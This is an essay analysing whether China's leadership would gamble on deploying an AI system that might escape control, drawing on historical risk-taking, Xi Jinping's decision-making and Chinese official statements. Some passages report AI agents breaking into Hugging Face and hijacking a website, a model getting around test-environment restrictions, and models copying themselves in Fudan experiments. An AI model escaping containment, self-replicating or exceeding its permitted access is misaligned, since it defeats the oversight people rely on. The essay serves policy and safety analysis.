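China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It then built a small force and is thought to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles for decades. This made an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but it also made the force easier to destroy in a surprise attack. China long accepted that vulnerability, even though it was weak and feared the United States and later the Soviet Union as well.

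China's nuclear restraint has ended in the 2020s, at least in numbers. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of the decade, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Commercial satellite photographs in 2021 showed China digging about 300 missile silos in its deserts. China is also developing the ability to fire on warning, before enemy missiles land, which would make it more vulnerable to false alarms than its old posture did. Russia and the United States have run that risk for decades. Even so, China seems less willing than it used to be to accept weakness in exchange for safety, and some of its strategists may think about AI in the same way.

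Nuclear power is a clearer example of caution. When the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, China had more reactors under construction than any other country. Five days later, its cabinet stopped approving new ones and ordered inspections of all the rest. It resumed approvals only in late 2012, under stricter standards and only for coastal sites. Officials had talked of at least 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but set a target of 58. In February 2012, during China's pause, the US regulator approved two new reactors in Georgia over the objection of its chairman, who wanted a firmer commitment to learn from Fukushima.

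The pause after Fukushima shows that Beijing can slow down a prestigious technology in response to another country's accident. But China could burn coal instead, and it was not racing anyone to build reactors. The Fukushima accident was also televised worldwide, whereas an AI accident inside an American company might stay secret.

The case of He Jiankui is more ambiguous. In November 2018 He, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Drexel and Kelley treat this as typical Chinese recklessness, and note that he was praised at first and that the authorities turned on him only after an international outcry. They also think the later rules left loopholes. But a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for illegal medical practice, and found that he had forged ethics documents.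 In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

Beijing failed to notice this experiment and then punished the person responsible; it does not seem to have chosen to run it. The equivalent in AI would be a company that ran a dangerous system without telling the government. The threat of prison might deter some founders, but punishment would come too late if the system had already escaped.

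Accidents at biological facilities have been less conspicuous. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant on its exhaust gas, and the bacteria that drifted out infected more than 10,000 people. The Lanzhou leak was similar to the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979 but milder, and this time the city eventually published the number of victims.

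### Do states slightly behind take the greatest risks?

The claim about states slightly behind comes from a single footnoted sentence in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers. The *Foreign Affairs* article makes much the same claim about ambitious challengers, but all the examples that follow are Chinese. A claim about who takes the greatest risks also needs examples of leading states.

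Some evidence suggests that trailing states take more risks. The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, Mayak, in a rush to break the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, and from 1949 it poured highly radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. The American plant at Hanford also polluted the Columbia River, but people near Mayak received far larger doses. Britain was also behind when it pushed its reactors at Windscale beyond their original purpose to make material for a hydrogen bomb. One of them caught fire in October 1957 and spread radioactive iodine across the countryside.

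But the United States took large risks when it was ahead. In July 1945 it was about to become the only country with a tested atomic bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, insisted on holding the Trinity test on July 16 so that Truman would know the result when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Storms threatened to bring radioactive rain down on local residents. Groves allowed a short delay but refused to move the date.

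In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that it expected to yield four to six megatons. The bomb yielded about fourteen and, according to a contemporary account republished by the Future of Life Institute, poisoned several hundred people with radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would hardly react, so no one foresaw the size of the explosion. The bomber patrols of the 1960s, however, were a known risk. For most of the decade the United States kept aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, although it had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. A crash scattered plutonium over a Spanish village in 1966, but the patrols continued until another crash in Greenland two years later.

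The race to the moon reversed the expected pattern, since the Soviets were slightly behind but more cautious than the Americans. In late 1968 American officials heard that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts around the moon. NASA responded by sending three astronauts into lunar orbit on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, which had suffered serious engine trouble on its previous launch. The Soviets had a capsule nearly ready, but its uncrewed test flights kept going wrong, and they held their cosmonauts back.

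Being behind probably did lead some crash programmes, above all the Soviet ones, to take more risks, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of poverty and dictatorship. Mayak's managers would have been careless with villagers' lives in any race. Fear of losing the lead also seems to have influenced American officials nearly as much as being behind influenced Soviet ones.

The people who took these risks were also rarely in danger from them. Farmers lived downwind of Trinity, villagers drank from the river below Mayak, and workers in a ceramics factory breathed the anthrax. Leaders in Moscow and Washington could expect to survive these hazards. Losing control of a very powerful AI would threaten Xi Jinping and his colleagues personally, so a government's carelessness with other people's safety is a poor guide to how its leaders would act when they were in danger themselves.

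## Xi Jinping and the way China decides

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and would almost certainly make the final decision on whether to use a dangerous AI. His choice would depend on his attitude to risk and on what the people around him dared to tell him. Outsiders cannot observe either directly, but research on other rulers gives a starting point.

### Which rulers use force

Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They examined which of these leaders started militarized disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to wars. A leader's baseline chance of starting one in a given year was about 12%. It was 18% for leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat, and 17% for former rebels. Leaders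 who had fought in a regular army hardly differed from civilians. Horowitz and Stam suggest that people become familiar with force through service and learn the harm it does through combat, and that rebels tend to like risk in the first place.

Xi belongs to the first group. He was a uniformed secretary to Geng Biao, a senior defence official, from 1979 to 1982, and has never fought. In highly autocratic states, a leader's military service without combat raised the yearly chance of starting a dispute by about 15 percentage points. That finding would put Xi among the more dangerous leaders, but three years in a defence official's office is a thin basis for predicting what someone will do four decades later. Sending warships to threaten a neighbour is also very different from risking national ruin.

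Countries that expect trouble might prefer leaders with a military background, which would make the background look more important than it is. Horowitz and Stam checked this by examining leaders whose predecessors died of natural causes. The result for leaders who had served without seeing combat held, though in a much smaller sample.

They later worked with Cali Ellis on a broader dataset, described in *Introducing the LEAD Dataset*, that adds information on leaders' childhood, education, family life and careers. *Leader Risk across Geography and Time* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) combines such information into an index of each leader's propensity to start conflicts and compares the index with traditional explanations of war. In *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, Serwer (2016) called their book unnecessary in principle, since everyone outside academic political science already knows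 that individuals matter. Predicting what one particular leader will do is much harder, and averages over thousands of leaders don't help much.

Findings on age show how unstable such averages can be. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, by Horowitz, Stam and Rose McDermott, examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders started and escalated more disputes, but the pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where one ruler dominates. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) studied close elections between candidates of very different ages, where chance largely decided who won. In that study, countries were much less likely to enter a military conflict when the older candidate won. Xi is 73, and for a ruler like him both papers point weakly towards caution, although the second covers only democracies.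 But an old ruler also has fewer years of life to lose in a catastrophe.

Regime type is probably a better guide. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks argues that senior officials in some dictatorships can hold a ruler to account for a foolish war. Civilian officials tend to be sceptical of force, and Weeks finds that civilian regimes where officials have this power are no more belligerent than democracies. Military juntas are more warlike because the officers who could restrain the ruler are readier to fight. In personalist regimes nobody can reliably restrain or remove the ruler, and the people who come to power are often unusually willing to use force.

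China was close to the restrained civilian type under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Xi abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, began a third term as party leader in 2022 and has not named a successor. So Weeks's point about accountability applies to China more each year. Her point about who reaches the top fits less well, because Xi rose through patient work in provincial government, not through violence.

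### Profiling Xi from a distance

Governments have long tried to assess foreign rulers they cannot interview. Dekleva (2023), in *21st Century Leadership Analysis and Strategic Thinking*, traces the practice to 1943, when the head of American wartime intelligence asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a profile of Hitler. Langer thought suicide was the most plausible end for Hitler if Germany lost.

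Kenneth Dekleva, a former State Department psychiatrist, has profiled Xi in the same biographical tradition. Xi's father was a senior official whom Mao purged in 1962, and Xi spent most of his teens and early twenties in a poor village during the Cultural Revolution. In a 2018 profile for The Diplomat, Dekleva stressed Xi's discipline and concentration of power, but also his adaptability. In a 2024 interview with the magazine, *Leadership Psychology of China's Xi Jinping*, he described Xi as patient and cautious when outcomes are uncertain. That may be right, but biography can be made to fit almost any conclusion. A childhood like Xi's could leave someone with a deep fear of disorder or with the belief that he can survive whatever happens.

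Other researchers try to be more systematic by counting words. In leadership-trait analysis, which the political scientist Margaret Hermann developed, software scores speeches for traits such as distrust and need for power. Researchers use operational-code analysis to try to infer a leader's beliefs about politics, including how hostile the world is and how far one can control events. Its software classifies the verbs in a speech by who is acting and how cooperative or hostile the action is.

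In *Prospect Theory, Operational Code Analysis, and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Feng and He (2018) applied this method to 73 of Xi's foreign affairs speeches from 2008 to 2015. Xi's score for belief in control was significantly higher in 2014 and 2015 than before he took power. They used the score to judge whether he saw himself as gaining or losing, and then used prospect theory to predict that he would be cautious in the two crises of 2014.

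One of those crises began in May, when a Chinese state company moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claims. Anti-Chinese riots followed, and China withdrew the rig in July, a month ahead of schedule. The other began in August, when a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane, within 50 to 100 feet by US accounts. Beijing protested the patrols but then negotiated rules for such encounters. By contrast, Hu's score fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, a year when China took a hard line over islands that Japan and the Philippines claimed.

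If Feng and He are right, Xi is most careful when he feels in control and more likely to take risks when he doesn't. An American breakthrough in AI could make him lose that sense of control.

Their evidence is fragile, though. The score for control depends largely on how often the speaker's own side is the one acting, so it rises when a president announces Chinese investments around the world, whether or not he feels more in control. Speechwriters draft the texts and the government translates them. Hu's score for 2012 rests on six speeches, and Xi's score for 2014 covers the whole year, including months after both crises had ended. China also helped to start both crises, which does not seem cautious. Feng and He acknowledge that Xi's speeches may express a consensus among senior officials instead of his own beliefs.

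*An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers* (2018) avoids the last problem by treating official documents as evidence of what a generation of leaders believed. The documents from Xi's first years describe the world as less friendly than earlier documents did, and put more weight on threats and promises.

A simpler approach is to assume that Xi believes the ideology he professes. Rudd (2022), in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, describes a Marxist-inspired conviction that history is irreversibly on China's side. Someone who believed this would have little reason to gamble, at least until events seemed to refute it. However, the Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022) warns that outsiders rely on ideology partly because they can read it in an otherwise opaque system. It also argues that claims of Chinese strategic coherence play down serious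 faults in how the country makes policy.

### What Xi has done

Xi's conduct is better evidence than his speeches. In the South China Sea, China began building artificial islands in late 2013 and later put runways and missiles on them, although Xi had said in 2015 that it did not intend to militarize them. Chinese ships have rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a sailor lost a thumb. The Philippines is an American ally, so these actions show some willingness to take risks as well as a wish for control. But each step was too small to be worth a war, and Beijing agreed to a temporary arrangement with Manila a month after the boarding.

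Xi's handling of Hong Kong is mainly evidence that he wants control. Huge protests went on for months in 2019, but he did not send in the army. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that let it jail the opposition. It accepted American sanctions and the loss of the city's special trading status, but there was almost no chance that another country would intervene.

Xi has shown both a willingness to take risks and caution over Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China fired missiles over it and held exercises around it. Large exercises have since become routine, and each carries some risk of a collision that escalates. Yet Xi has not imposed a blockade or seized even the small Taiwanese islands within sight of the Chinese coast.

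The most revealing case is zero-COVID, the policy of trying to stamp out every outbreak. For almost three years Xi accepted enormous economic damage to avoid a risk that most other governments had decided to live with. Shanghai was under lockdown for about two months in 2022. That December, after protests in many cities and with the virus already spreading out of control, the government dropped most restrictions within days. It was winter, and many of the oldest people had not had a booster. Outside estimates of the deaths that followed mostly range from one to two million, far above the official count.

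This looks like a strong wish for control, followed by a gamble once control had failed, though perhaps it was more a surrender than a gamble, since the policy was collapsing anyway. Still, the government had had a year to prepare an exit but had not, probably because few officials wanted to plan for the failure of a policy Xi had personally endorsed. An AI policy could go the same way, with years of caution ending in a hurried, unprepared decision.

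Xi's military purges show how much he will give up for control. In 2022, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members, including Xi. The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reports that only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a former head of the commission's discipline body, remain. It also cites a count of more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping makes rare public reference to recent military purges* (2026) adds that the purged officers include leaders of the nuclear forces.

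The most prominent victim was Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, who had known Xi for many years and fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China announced the removal of two top generals in September over alleged disloyalty and corruption. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Post that the purge would probably limit preparations for a major conflict in the short term (republished by Infobae as *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China*, 2026).

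Xi seems willing to risk weakening the army to make it more obedient, which would be a strange choice if he expected to fight soon. It also suggests that he fears disloyalty at home at least as much as falling behind abroad. He did not knowingly accept a large chance of national ruin in any of these cases.

### When the ruler's interest differs from the country's

Xi especially dreads the party losing power. In a speech soon after taking office, quoted by the Asan Forum, he asked why the Soviet party had collapsed and blamed the loss of its beliefs and ideals. According to leaked extracts, he also complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. Xi considers it a betrayal that Gorbachev let his country lose peacefully, so Xi's enmity may be higher than Gorbachev's was.

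For a ruler, losing power can be as bad as national ruin. The fear of losing power can lead a ruler to take a desperate risk to keep it, which is known as gambling for resurrection, but it can also discourage a gamble on AI. The party does not tolerate independent powers, and an AI system that spread through China's networks and ignored orders would be one, even if it never killed anyone.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of winning the race, a 5% chance of ruining the country, and a 20% chance of escaping in a way that brings down the party but leaves China no worse off than defeat would. Otherwise it fails and China loses. With enmity at 0.5, the gamble is worth −0.425 to the country, which is better than certain defeat at −0.5.

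| Whose interest | Value of certain defeat | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | −0.5 | −0.425 | Gamble |
| A ruler who would keep power after defeat | −0.5 | −0.525 | Hold back |
| A ruler who would probably lose power after defeat | −0.9 | −0.745 | Gamble |

Both rulers in the table treat losing power as ruin. A secure ruler is therefore more careful than the country's interest requires, while an insecure one has a strong reason to gamble. Xi looks secure today because he has removed nearly everyone who could replace him. But he has made himself responsible for everything, so he would find it hard to blame anyone else if China lost a contest he had called decisive.

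### Who could deploy a powerful system

Formally, the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the party, makes the biggest decisions, but in practice Xi dominates it. According to the Asan Forum, he also runs policy through small central party groups that design it and coordinate the ministries. A deliberate national gamble would need approval at this level, if only because pooling several companies' chips would require an order from the centre.

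The armed forces answer to the party, and Xi chairs the commission that commands them. The armed forces appear to rely heavily on models trained by civilian companies. The policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give them access to such technology, though Remler notes that practical friction slows its adoption. With the commission nearly empty, no general could easily launch a major AI operation without Xi, or push him into one as Ludendorff and Hindenburg pushed the Kaiser. Officers might still take smaller risks without his approval. Feng and He mention scholars who blame the 2014 interception of the American plane on local officers acting without permission.

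Private companies hold most of the technical power. Remler counts seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Before offering a model to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and enter the product in a central registry, and regulators can demand access to training data and model parameters. These rules give Beijing a veto over public services but much less control over a company's internal AI research, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover it.

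A company could therefore create a national danger before anyone in government had made a decision. The oil rig crisis is a mild precedent, since a leading scholar in Beijing told Feng and He that it had surprised even the foreign ministry to some extent. Publishing a model's weights would be much harder to undo than moving an oil rig.

That would not yet be a gamble by the Chinese state, but Beijing would have to decide how to respond once it found out. It could shut the system down, as it halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. Or it might see the system as an opportunity.

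### Whether Xi would hear the bad news

One real advantage of concentrated power is that a secure ruler can back down in a crisis. Feng and He trace Xi's retreats in 2014 to his confidence in his power. The abrupt end of zero-COVID also shows that he can abandon a policy closely tied to his name. In Japan in 1941, by contrast, power was so divided that nobody could make the army give up China.

The disadvantage is that officials suppress bad news, and Xi's purges have probably made this worse. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst quoted by Infobae, says Xi has a pattern of purging subordinates who seemed loyal. If loyalty doesn't protect them, officials have even less reason to speak up. Zhang Youxia was one of the few people near Xi who had experienced war and had the standing to warn him about it.

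Officials can change Xi's decision by softening a warning, even if they still pass it on. Suppose engineers put the risk of disaster at 30%, and each of four layers of officials reduces the estimate by a fifth before passing it up. Xi would be told that the risk is about 12%. With a 20% chance of winning and enmity at 0.5, the highest acceptable risk under the earlier formula is 20%, so he would approve a gamble that he would have rejected if he had seen the engineers' estimate.

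Xi does have other sources. In February 2025 he held a televised meeting with the heads of private companies, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. But a founder who wants chips and official favour has reason to sound confident. More junior engineers may know more about the danger but have no way to reach Xi.

Fear can also make officials too cautious. An official who approved a system that later escaped could expect prison or worse, while one who asked for more tests would probably suffer only for being slow. Chinese officials have often responded to Xi's anti-corruption campaign by avoiding decisions. Normally this habit would slow a dangerous deployment. It would offer less protection if Xi had already made clear that China must not lose, because asking for more tests might then look disloyal.

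## Whether China's government would see the deployment as a gamble

An honest warning about a dangerous AI system would restrain Xi only if he believed it. To gamble knowingly, a government has to believe both that the system could decide the contest with its rival and that the system could escape control. A government that lacked either belief would behave differently.

### Four combinations of belief

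Suppose a state faces certain defeat in the AI race but has a system that would give it a 20% chance of winning. If its leaders think AI is decisive, they might put enmity at 0.5. If they see AI as one important industry among several, losing the race is only a setback, and they might put enmity at 0.05. By the simple rule, d/w < e/(1 − e), the first group would accept a risk of disaster up to 20% and the second only about 1%. Suppose also that leaders estimate this risk at 15% if they take loss of control seriously and at 0.5% if they don't.

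| Could AI be decisive? | Could it escape? | Highest risk they would accept | Risk they expect | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 15% | Use it as a knowing gamble |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.5% | Use it and think it safe |
| No | Yes | 1% | 15% | Leave it switched off |
| No | No | 1% | 0.5% | Use it like any other product |

Leaders would deploy the system in three of the four combinations, but only one is a gamble in the sense used here. Leaders who thought AI decisive but controllable would rush to deploy a dangerous system without feeling reckless. Learning the true risk would stop them if it were 25%, but at 15% they would still go ahead, aware of the danger.

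The two beliefs tend to go together, because both depend on AI becoming far more capable than it is today. An official who doubts that will happen has little reason to expect either dominance or disaster. Strong new evidence of AI's power would probably push Beijing towards both beliefs. But officials who had staked their careers on a system would find it easier to believe in its power than in its danger.

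### What officials have said about losing control

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversaw an AI safety framework published in September 2024. According to Mint's summary of Reuters reporting, the framework says it cannot be ruled out that future systems might acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power. This risk appeared near the end of a long list that was mostly about bias, data leaks and harmful content. An update in September 2025 gave it more prominence by adding the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this meant preventing AI from "breaking loose" and threatening human beings. Some Chinese officials have therefore taken the possibility seriously for at least two years. But both versions are voluntary, so neither obliges a company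 to stop developing anything.

More senior figures took up the subject in the summer of 2026. In June the premier, Li Qiang, told business leaders in Dalian that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Li seems to have meant that governments might regulate too slowly, a much broader worry than an AI escaping its makers' control.

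Xi was more specific in July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he stressed that AI must always be under human control. The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), adds that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. But Xi also called for open-source development and for AI in every industry. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and did not say what should happen if it could not do both.

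Xi also said AI should be "secure and controllable", an ambiguous phrase. Chinese officials have used it since the mid-2010s for computer equipment that foreign governments cannot tap or switch off. "Controllable" AI can therefore mean AI that does not depend on American suppliers, or AI that obeys its makers.

The speech is vaguer on whether AI could be decisive. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three spread to many countries, and none gave the country that invented it permanent dominance. However, China industrialised late, and its leaders partly blame that for the century of humiliation, so they may find the steam engine a less reassuring precedent than an American would.

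A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a commentary on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026) explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal, and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. It also presented sceptics' views, but concluded that the risk is real and no longer science fiction.

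Zhong blamed the Hugging Face incident on the American preference for letting the market lead. That explanation could be dangerous if officials believe it, because it implies that an AI under the party's supervision would be safer. An official who thinks loss of control is an American failing might take a warning about a Chinese system as a sign of a fixable engineering mistake. Yet in August, according to Mint, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around restrictions in a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute.

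### What the spy chief was worried about

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's own magazine. The *Los Angeles Times* described it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. The Chinese summary in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives a different impression. Chen lists six risks:

- hostile forces spreading political rumours with fake videos and automated accounts
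- cyberattacks, which American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make cheaper and faster
- foreign spies collecting Chinese data, and Chinese users handing it over
- other countries using their lead in AI to hold China back
- disruption to society from biased, opaque or unaccountable systems
- a change in warfare, in which better algorithms win the initiative on the battlefield

Nearly all of these dangers involve other people using AI against China, and none involves an AI escaping its makers, though the fifth comes closest. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* likewise finds Chen more worried about foreign forces using AI to overthrow the party than about AI getting out of control.

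Chen thinks AI matters a great deal for national power and calls it "the main arena of global technological competition" (*2026*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). Chen's remedies for AI's risks include a national platform for monitoring them and regular safety guidance for companies. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境* reports that Chen also wants more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI. Someone who mainly fears dependence on America would see developing AI faster as a safety measure. Of the officials who have written about AI at length, Chen comes closest to thinking it decisive but controllable.

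Chen's ministry has noticed that AI can misbehave on its own. Four days after the article appeared, the ministry publicised a case in which AI hijacked a website and secretly built an "underground forum" there, according to China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). This was apparently the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, which made it another American failure and so convenient to publicise.

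### The warning about human survival

The November issue of *Qiushi*, a leading party journal, had the starkest language so far. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing added, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing also described AI as reshaping the international balance of power, so the article contained both beliefs needed for a knowing gamble.

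Qing treated an intelligence explosion only as a danger, and did not say that the first country to go through one would dominate the others. Anyone who accepted that account would have good reason to leave a dangerous system switched off.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It calls for safety red lines but does not define them, and it recommends that regulators leave industry room to experiment. It proposes starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of its proposals would commit China to limit self-improving AI, admit inspectors or halt a training run.

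Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning almost word for word later that month, so it was not one author's slip. On 1 December, the party newspaper People's Daily returned to a view that is uncontroversial in Beijing. Its *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) called security and controllability an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development.

### Whether the warnings are meant for foreigners

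Xi and Li were both addressing international conferences, where talk of safety makes China look responsible and the United States reckless. In the same passage of the Shanghai speech, Xi also criticised countries that put their own security above everyone else's, a clear reference to American export controls. Suppose Beijing would be 90% likely to issue such warnings if it believed them and 60% likely if it only wanted to look responsible. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Beijing believed the warnings should then raise that only to 60%.

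Texts written for a domestic audience are better evidence. The 2024 framework was for Chinese companies, and *Qiushi* tells party officials what the leadership wants them to think. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), a paper by a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, discusses how to prevent AI's equivalent of the Chernobyl accident and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup safeguards. A student's paper is not policy, but the school trains senior officials, and a paper in a Chinese-language management journal is unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners.

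Scientists have also been able to bring the idea to China's leaders for some time. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists and other thinkers, not only Xi, help to shape Chinese policy. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on technical defences against the risks of artificial general intelligence. Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

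The only direct testimony about private opinion in Beijing comes second-hand from an unnamed US official, who told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks of AI (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*). But Chen's six risks are mostly about China's enemies, so even if the official is right, this shows that Beijing privately fears for the party's hold on power, not that it expects AI to escape.

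Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the same newspaper that China is increasingly worried about loss of control and has been watching the American incidents very closely. Remler had no doubt that the party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants a negotiated solution. The two views are compatible, because a government can fear an escaped AI and still prefer to deal with the danger alone.

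### What Chinese laboratories say

China's leading companies talk openly about building AI as capable as people. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence, which might take two, five or ten years, and that China could not remain a follower for ever. The Politburo used similar language in April 2023, when it called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either human-level AI or AI with many uses, and Chinese officials may not all mean the same thing by it.

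Many Western observers think the Chinese take general AI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba is a clear exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was now certain to arrive but was only the beginning, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. He expected it to help solve problems in medicine, energy and climate, and said much less about what might go wrong. He was also selling cloud computing, which may have led him to exaggerate.

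Other people in the industry do discuss AI's dangers, but often not the danger that it will disobey instructions. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should warn the public. He was predicting the loss of jobs, and an AI could cause mass unemployment while doing everything it was told.

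The most relevant Chinese research on AI escape comes from universities and state-backed laboratories. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's model started a working copy in nine out of ten trials, and Meta's did so in five. Starting a copy on the same machine is much easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, but the researchers treated the result as evidence that AI had already crossed a red line.

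In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels for several dangers, including loss of control. The laboratory tested recent models and found that none had reached the highest warning level. Most were at the safest level for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were not.

Chinese companies have been slower to adopt such practices. The Future of Life Institute's safety index gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in July 2025, although the best American company got only a C+. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may understate testing that Chinese companies do privately or for regulators. Even so, Beijing would have to rely on a company's engineers for any warning about a new system, and on this evidence some engineers may not have looked for the danger.

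### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement and add that they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit if Washington fears China. That motive is a good reason to distrust the companies' claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing in public.

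China's published plans give priority to putting AI into wide use, which suggests that its government does not expect a single breakthrough to be decisive. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "prioritize application-oriented development", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Four months later the government launched its "AI Plus" programme to put AI to work in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, administration and foreign cooperation. The programme's main target is for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027.

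Beijing's treatment of American chips is even harder to reconcile with a sprint. In 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weakened AI chip, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, and they later told some of the largest to stop ordering another model. They wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and feared hidden back doors. If the government had thought the next two or three years would decide the contest, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. Accepting a delay makes more sense if it expected to compete for decades.

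There is some evidence on the other side. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that US officials have found Chinese-linked entities trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, which suggests that China ultimately wants the same capabilities. Xi has also called for China to mobilise resources nationwide for AI. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) interprets his appearance in Shanghai as a sign that AI is becoming a central part of China's geopolitical strategy.

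Most of this shows that China is competing hard in AI, which nobody disputes. Stealing a model makes sense whether China wants to follow the Americans or overtake them. A state programme to reach superintelligence first would need a large share of China's scarce computing capacity, and a new data centre big enough to house it would be visible from space. Beijing could take over existing company data centres more quietly, but that would leave companies with fewer chips for their customers, which outsiders would probably notice. It therefore seems likely that no such programme exists yet, though Beijing could start one quickly if it changed its mind.

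### What Beijing has paid for safety

The best example of Beijing accepting a delay for the sake of control is from 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and although China was behind, its regulators did not let companies open similar chatbots to the general public until the end of August 2023.

The regulators were guarding against dangers other than losing control of AI. The standard that companies use to test chatbots lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the state, and none of them is an AI escaping control. A 2025 campaign in which the authorities removed more than 3,500 AI products mostly targeted unregistered services and abuses such as fake videos. This shows that Beijing will restrain AI companies when it sees a threat to the party. That willingness could prevent a gamble only if Beijing saw loss of control as that kind of threat.

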